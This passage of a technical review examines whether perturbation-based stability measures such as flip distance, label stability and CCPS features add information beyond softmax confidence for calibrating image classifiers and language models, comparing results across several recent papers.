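None of the three measures depends on the correct answer. In the three-class example, their values are the same whether the correct token is A, B or C. Checking calibration requires labelled examples, because calibration depends on the correct answers.

### Stable errors and fragile correct answers

Suppose a language model is trained on text that calls Sydney the capital of Australia thousands of times and names the mayor of a small village only once. When asked for the capital, the model might score "Sydney" far above every other token, so that only a large change in the hidden state could change its answer. When asked for the mayor, it might score the right name barely above a wrong one. The false answer would then be more stable than the true one, and longer training on the same text could make it even more stable.

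Stable answers may still be right more often than fragile ones, because most of what is repeated in a model's training data is true. But this depends on the training data and can fail for a whole group of inputs at once. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six mild changes to each test image: a rotation of two degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, light noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. They define "label stability" as the share of these changes that leave the top class the same. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with only 2% of the training images of birds and cats. It recognized 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, compared with 77% after training on all the images. Label stability for these two classes fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

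The same thing happened with a set of retinal scans that had not been deliberately changed. Only 8% of the training images showed drusen (deposits under the retina), but a quarter of the test images did. One network recognized 12% of the drusen images, and its wrong predictions for the rest were as stable as its other predictions.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, give an example of a fragile correct answer. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and included the laboratory's floor area, which is irrelevant. The model correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 lower with the largest area than with the smallest, which makes its probability almost two thirds lower.

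### Changing calibration without changing flip distance

Temperature scaling can correct a classifier's calibration without changing any flip distance. Suppose a two-class classifier makes 100 predictions, each with a logit margin of 2, a confidence of 0.88 and a flip distance of 1. If 73 of the predictions are right, its ECE is 0.15. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the confidence to 0.73 and the ECE to almost zero, but the flip distance is still 1. If 88 of the predictions had been right, the original classifier would have been the calibrated one, so the flip distance doesn't show whether a classifier is calibrated.

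*Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) reports this pattern on three language tasks. Temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE on each task, for example from 0.142 to 0.071 on question answering, but did not change accuracy on altered inputs. Adversarial training raised that accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points but worsened calibration, increasing the ECE by 1.5 to 1.9 points.

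Stability measures can also miss severe underconfidence. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of one network for only 50 steps. It was right on 79% of images, but its average confidence was 0.26. They computed a consistency score, which averages label stability with one minus the average change in confidence. The score was 0.945 for this network and 0.955 for a fully trained version, which had 92% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.96. Comparing confidence with accuracy reveals the problem, but requires labels.

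With labelled data, one can convert a flip distance into a confidence. If a model was right on 70% of past answers with flip distances between 1 and 2, then 0.7 is a reasonable confidence for a new answer in that range. But each model needs its own conversion, which may fail on questions unlike those used to fit it.

### Training CCPS

CCPS learns such a conversion from many quantities at once. For each token it computes 75 features:

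- Twelve describe the unperturbed state. They include the token's probability, the logit margin and the entropy of the predictive distribution, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely.
- Three are the Jacobian norm, epsilon-to-flip and perturbation energy.
- Sixty come from 15 quantities computed at each of the five perturbation steps, such as the new logit margin and the KL divergence from the original distribution. CCPS records the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each.

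Four of these features carry almost no information because they summarize the distance between the original and perturbed hidden states. Apart from rounding, this distance takes the same values, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, for every token with a nonzero gradient.

The language model stays unchanged. The small network that turns these features into a confidence has 9,542 parameters for multiple-choice questions and about 22,000 for open-ended answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues first train its early layers to map right and wrong answers to separate regions, then train the whole network to predict correctness.

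The multiple-choice version was trained on answers to 18,650 questions from 16 public datasets. The method was tested on different questions, from MMLU and MMLU-Pro. MMLU has 14,042 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, which were used both with and without the answer options. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 harder questions in 14 subjects, often with more options. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each open-ended answer meant the same as the correct answer. The four language models had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and all are now old.

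The two strongest competitors were LitCab and calibration tuning. LitCab trains one linear layer that adjusts every token's logit, then uses the adjusted probability of the answer as its confidence. For an answer with several tokens, it takes the geometric mean of their probabilities. Calibration tuning trains the language model to judge whether its own answer is correct. Both need far more trainable parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, LitCab needs about 525 million and calibration tuning about 4.2 million.

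### Results of CCPS

The table gives the ECE and AUROC of each method in percent. Each value is an average over the subjects in the test.

| Test and model | ECE, CCPS | ECE, LitCab | ECE, calibration tuning | AUROC, CCPS | AUROC, LitCab | AUROC, calibration tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 62.8 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-14B | 6.3 | 45.6 | 12.1 | 81.6 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
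| MMLU, Mistral-Small-24B | 5.8 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 56.5 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 82.8 | 67.2 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 16.6 | 21.5 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 57.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B | 4.2 | 49.7 | 20.4 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 56.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Mistral-Small-24B | 4.5 | 32.2 | 17.8 | 77.2 | 60.1 | 54.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-32B | 4.6 | 48.4 | 38.0 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 49.9 |
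| Open-ended MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 69.3 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Open-ended MMLU, Qwen2.5-14B | 6.7 | 34.4 | 9.4 | 66.6 | 62.5 | 69.3 |
| Open-ended MMLU, Mistral-Small-24B | 6.8 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 71.4 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| Open-ended MMLU, Qwen2.5-32B | 8.7 | 28.4 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 62.3 | 56.3 |

CCPS had the lowest ECE of the three methods in all twelve settings. It had the highest AUROC in nine, tied with LitCab for Llama on multiple-choice MMLU, and had a lower AUROC than calibration tuning for the two smaller models on open-ended questions.

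The MMLU-Pro results are the best evidence for the calibration of CCPS. Llama answered 68% of the training questions correctly but only 34% of the MMLU-Pro questions. A classifier that had only learned the training accuracy would have been overconfident by more than 30 points, yet CCPS had an ECE of 4.5%. Its confidence must have fallen by about the right amount on the harder questions, even though it had no labelled examples from that test.

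The low ECE on ordinary MMLU is less informative, because accuracy there was close to accuracy in training. Qwen2.5-32B answered 84% of the training questions and 82% of the MMLU questions correctly. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 points across subjects, so a constant confidence of 0.84 would have had an average ECE of roughly 8%, not far above the 6.3% of CCPS. But CCPS could also distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 82.8%, which a constant confidence cannot do.

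Small samples also inflate the ECE. Some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions. On a subject of that size, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of about 7% if its confidence values were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Part of the 5.8% to 6.5% ECE for CCPS is therefore probably noise.

LitCab's very high ECE on the Qwen models may be unreliable because it doesn't fit the reported Brier scores. Within each bin, the average squared error is at least the square of the average error, so a Brier score cannot be below the square of the ECE. For LitCab with Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, Khanmohammadi and colleagues report an ECE of 43.2%, which implies a Brier score of at least 0.187, but the Brier score they report is 0.159. The figures for Qwen2.5-14B violate the same bound. The two scores cannot come from the same confidence values and the same averaging over subjects, so the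 size of the advantage over LitCab on these models is uncertain.

The CCPS paper also reports an accuracy for each method. Since it differs between methods, it must be the share of answers that each method correctly judged right or wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, CCPS reached 84.1%, while judging every answer right would have given 82.3%.

### Contribution of the three measures

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, to see which features the trained network relies on. High entropy in the original distribution lowered the estimated probability of a right answer. A large logit margin after perturbation and a large epsilon-to-flip often raised it.

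This analysis does not show how much worse CCPS would perform without those features. Many of the 75 overlap, and credit can be divided differently among overlapping features without changing the prediction. Perturbation energy, for example, is a fixed combination of the Jacobian norm and the mean KL divergence if its divisor is constant. The published plots also show the correlation between a feature's value and its SHAP value. This indicates whether the feature consistently raises or lowers confidence, but even a feature with a tiny effect can have a correlation close to 1.

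A direct test would train the same network once with only the twelve unperturbed features, once with the three measures added, and once with all 75. The published tables don't include this comparison or a network that uses only the three measures.

They also omit the simplest baseline, the probability that the language model gave to its own answer. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter. The logit temperature scaling baseline instead asks the model whether its answer is correct and rescales the logits for "yes" and "no". LitCab is closer to the missing baseline because it uses the answer's probability after a learned adjustment. It ties with CCPS on Llama, which suggests that a score built from the answer's probability can sometimes do as well as all 75 CCPS features. The Qwen results may be evidence against this, but a failure of LitCab's adjustment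 could also explain them.

### Information already in the hidden state

The main objection to using these measures for confidence is that, at the last layer, they add no information in principle. Once the emitted token is known, everything else they need is in the final hidden state $h$ and the output vectors, which are the same for every input. If $m(h)$ stands for the measures, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid h,\, m(h)) = P(\text{right} \mid h)$$

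An ideal classifier that already had the hidden state would gain nothing from the measures. It would also do no better than an ideal classifier given only the logits. Llama-3.1-8B has far more logits than hidden-state entries, so if the columns of the output matrix are linearly independent, the logits determine the hidden state exactly.

The objection is weaker if the measures are compared with the top probability alone. Two predictions by the same model can have equal top probabilities but different competing classes, and therefore different flip distances. The measures can add useful information to the top probability, but only if this difference in stability is related to correctness.

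The usual reply is that the measures make information already in the hidden state easier to learn from. To work out a flip distance from the hidden state, a classifier would have to compare the top token with every rival, using all 525 million output weights. A classifier with 9,542 parameters could not store those weights or learn them from 18,650 answers, but CCPS does the calculation for it in advance.

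The SAPLMA baseline supports the reply less than it seems to, because its training appears to have failed. SAPLMA trains a network of about a million parameters directly on hidden states, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a version that reads the final hidden state. On multiple-choice MMLU, its AUROC was about 50%, or chance level, for all four models. For Qwen2.5-32B, its ECE of 27% and Brier score of 0.225 are about what a constant confidence near 0.55 would give, although 84% of the training answers were correct. A probe that had learned even this proportion would have been far better calibrated. The comparison therefore shows that CCPS did better than this probe, but not that hidden states are hard to learn from.

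### Stability compared with confidence in image classifiers

Kalita and Singh tested directly whether stability helps identify errors once confidence is known. They perturbed images instead of hidden states, so the results depend on the whole network and could contain information that the original logits lack. Across 201 evaluations, they measured how well each score separated correct predictions from incorrect ones.

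| Networks | Evaluations | AUROC, top probability | AUROC, consistency score | AUROC, label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, only last layer trained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, only last layer trained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen different architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
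| Groups of five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The top probability was better on average than the consistency score for every group. For the convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with confidence of at least 0.9, where a second measure would be most useful, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the logit margin.

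They explain the result with an inequality. For the top class to change, its logit must lose to a rival's by at least the margin. If a perturbation changes the logits by a vector of length $\|\Delta\|_2$, the largest possible relative change between two logits is $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$, so a flip requires

$$\text{margin} \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

A prediction with a margin of 3 cannot flip if the logits move by a Euclidean distance of 2, because that changes the gap between any two logits by at most $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. The margin is known before any perturbation, so stability adds information about correctness only if the logits of wrong predictions move by a different amount from those of right predictions with the same starting logits.

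Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and measured how far the logits moved within each group. This distance separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. Adding the distance and label stability to a simple statistical model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by only 0.003.

No such test is needed to show that measures at the final hidden state are redundant with the logits, because the logits determine how far every perturbation moves them. The image results also give reason to doubt the reply, since even scores that could reflect new information did not help. They do not directly test CCPS, which uses larger steps in a chosen direction and trains a nonlinear network on many more features.

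### Exceptions under noise and attack

The consistency score did help when image distortion had made the network overconfident. On images with added noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. A score based on blurring alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

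Using this in practice requires knowing what kind of distortion to expect. Adding the stability scores raised a model's AUROC by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted it on labelled images with the same type of noise, and by 0.009 when they fitted it on clean images.

Stability also helped detect attacks. With pixel changes of at most 2/255, the consistency score distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The top probability scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack made the network very confident in the wrong class. An attacker could defeat the detector by also trying to make the false prediction stable, but at a limit of 4/255 this added goal reduced the share of successful attacks from 98% to 6%.

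These gains cannot carry over to the last layer. Blurring helps because it changes the image and sends it through the whole network again, which may remove the distortion. Perturbing the distorted image's final hidden state only shows how the fixed output layer responds near that state.

### Sensitivity compared with entropy in language models

Hiremath and Hiremath argue that a language model should be uncertain wherever its output is sensitive. Their score subtracts the entropy $H$ from the average divergence $D$ between the predictive distributions for the original input $x$ and $K$ altered versions of it:

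$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} D\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr) - \lambda H$$

The altered versions include paraphrases, small edits to words or punctuation, and edits chosen to change the output. By default, $K$ is 4 and $\lambda$ is 1. A high score means the prediction is confident but fragile, as in the two-class example above, where the top probability is 0.9 and the output vectors are far apart.

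On question answering, a model trained to keep this score low had an AUROC of 0.741 for predicting errors, compared with 0.621 for the ordinary model. The ECE fell from 0.142 to 0.058, and accuracy on altered inputs rose from 62% to 73%. Training can therefore improve calibration and robustness together, even though neither guarantees the other.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the score, because the model changed too. When the researchers removed both of their training additions, every result was identical to the ordinary model's, including the AUROC of 0.621. Either the score was no better than the usual confidence on an ordinary model, or this row did not use the score. The researchers also do not name the models or datasets, which makes the results hard to check.

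Their theoretical argument has a more serious problem. They claim that a model's worst-case risk under perturbation is at most its ordinary risk plus a multiple of the score and a correction term. This bound fails for a model whose probabilities are exactly right, have positive entropy and never change under perturbation. The model's worst-case risk equals its ordinary risk, and the correction term is zero. But its score is negative because its sensitivity is zero, so the bound would put the worst case below the ordinary risk. The proof replaces a maximum with a smaller average and reverses an inequality involving entropy. The claimed link between a high score and a high ECE relies on the same result.

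Mishra and colleagues offer a cleaner test of what hidden states add to entropy. They wrote 155 sets of four physics problems, each differing in one irrelevant detail, and verified with algebra software that the detail could not affect the answer. They called a model sensitive to a set if the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive to 50% of 140 sets and Llama-3.1-8B to 23%. The effect was often largest when an irrelevant number was close to the answer. For example, adding a torque of 6.9 newton-metres to a problem whose answer was 6.928 lowered the log-probability by 10.

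They then tried to predict sensitivity before Qwen generated an answer. A simple classifier trained on hidden states from the 18th of Qwen's 28 layers had an AUROC of 0.760, while one that used only the entropy of the next-token distribution had 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.074 to 0.141, so it is unclear which was better. The hidden-state classifier had a slightly lower Brier score, 0.204 against 0.214, but the entropy classifier had a lower ECE. The researchers also picked the 18th layer because it gave the best result, which slightly favours the hidden-state classifier.

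Sensitivity, the target in this experiment, was only moderately related to correctness. Its correlation with the output of a separate classifier trained to predict right answers was −0.35. Qwen therefore tended to be more likely to get sensitive problems wrong, but many did not fit the pattern. Since entropy takes almost no extra computation, a method based on hidden states should at least be compared with it.

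### Searching for confident errors

Flip distance can also be used to search for mistakes among confident predictions. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, start from the fact that more confident predictions usually need larger perturbations to flip. They fit a curve that gives the typical distance at each level of confidence, then subtract it from each prediction's own distance:

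$$\text{distance to a flip} - \text{distance expected at that confidence}$$

If predictions with a confidence of 0.9 typically flip after a change of 0.30, one that flips after 0.10 has a value of −0.20. The method selects the predictions with the lowest values for a person to check, and it needs no labels until that check.

Bennette and colleagues measure flip distance as the average absolute change per feature, not the L2 norm. Their method treats the classifier as a black box without gradients, so they train a neural network to imitate it. They then follow that network's gradient in small steps until the real classifier's prediction changes. The distance they find is an upper bound on the flip distance.

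They judge the search by dividing the number of errors it finds by the number expected from the confidence values. Fifty predictions with a confidence of 0.9 should contain five errors, so finding ten would give a ratio of 2. They tested the method on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, trained on deliberately biased samples from three small datasets. Each search checked 50 of 250 predictions with confidence above 0.65, and they repeated it 100 times.

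On sentences about films, the flip-distance method found about as many errors as expected, while random selection and three other search methods found fewer. On speech sounds, it found about twice as many as expected from early in the search, while random selection stayed close to the expected number. On yeast proteins, every method found more errors than expected, and the flip-distance method exceeded the expected number by the most.

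The ranking in the yeast result must have come from errors in the estimated flip distances or the fitted curve, because the true flip distance added no information beyond confidence. The classifier was linear with two classes, so the distance between its output vectors was the same for every input, and confidence alone determined the flip distance. With exact distances and a perfect curve, every prediction would have had a value of zero. The errors may have steered the search towards confidence levels where the classifier was especially overconfident.

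The classifier for speech sounds had a curved boundary, so two predictions with the same confidence could have different flip distances. Its result is better evidence that an unusually short distance can indicate an error, and it fits the finding that stability helps when confidence is misleading. But this classifier was overconfident mainly at lower confidence levels, so the ratio also depends on which levels the search sampled. Comparing predictions with the same confidence would separate the effect of distance from the effect of confidence level.
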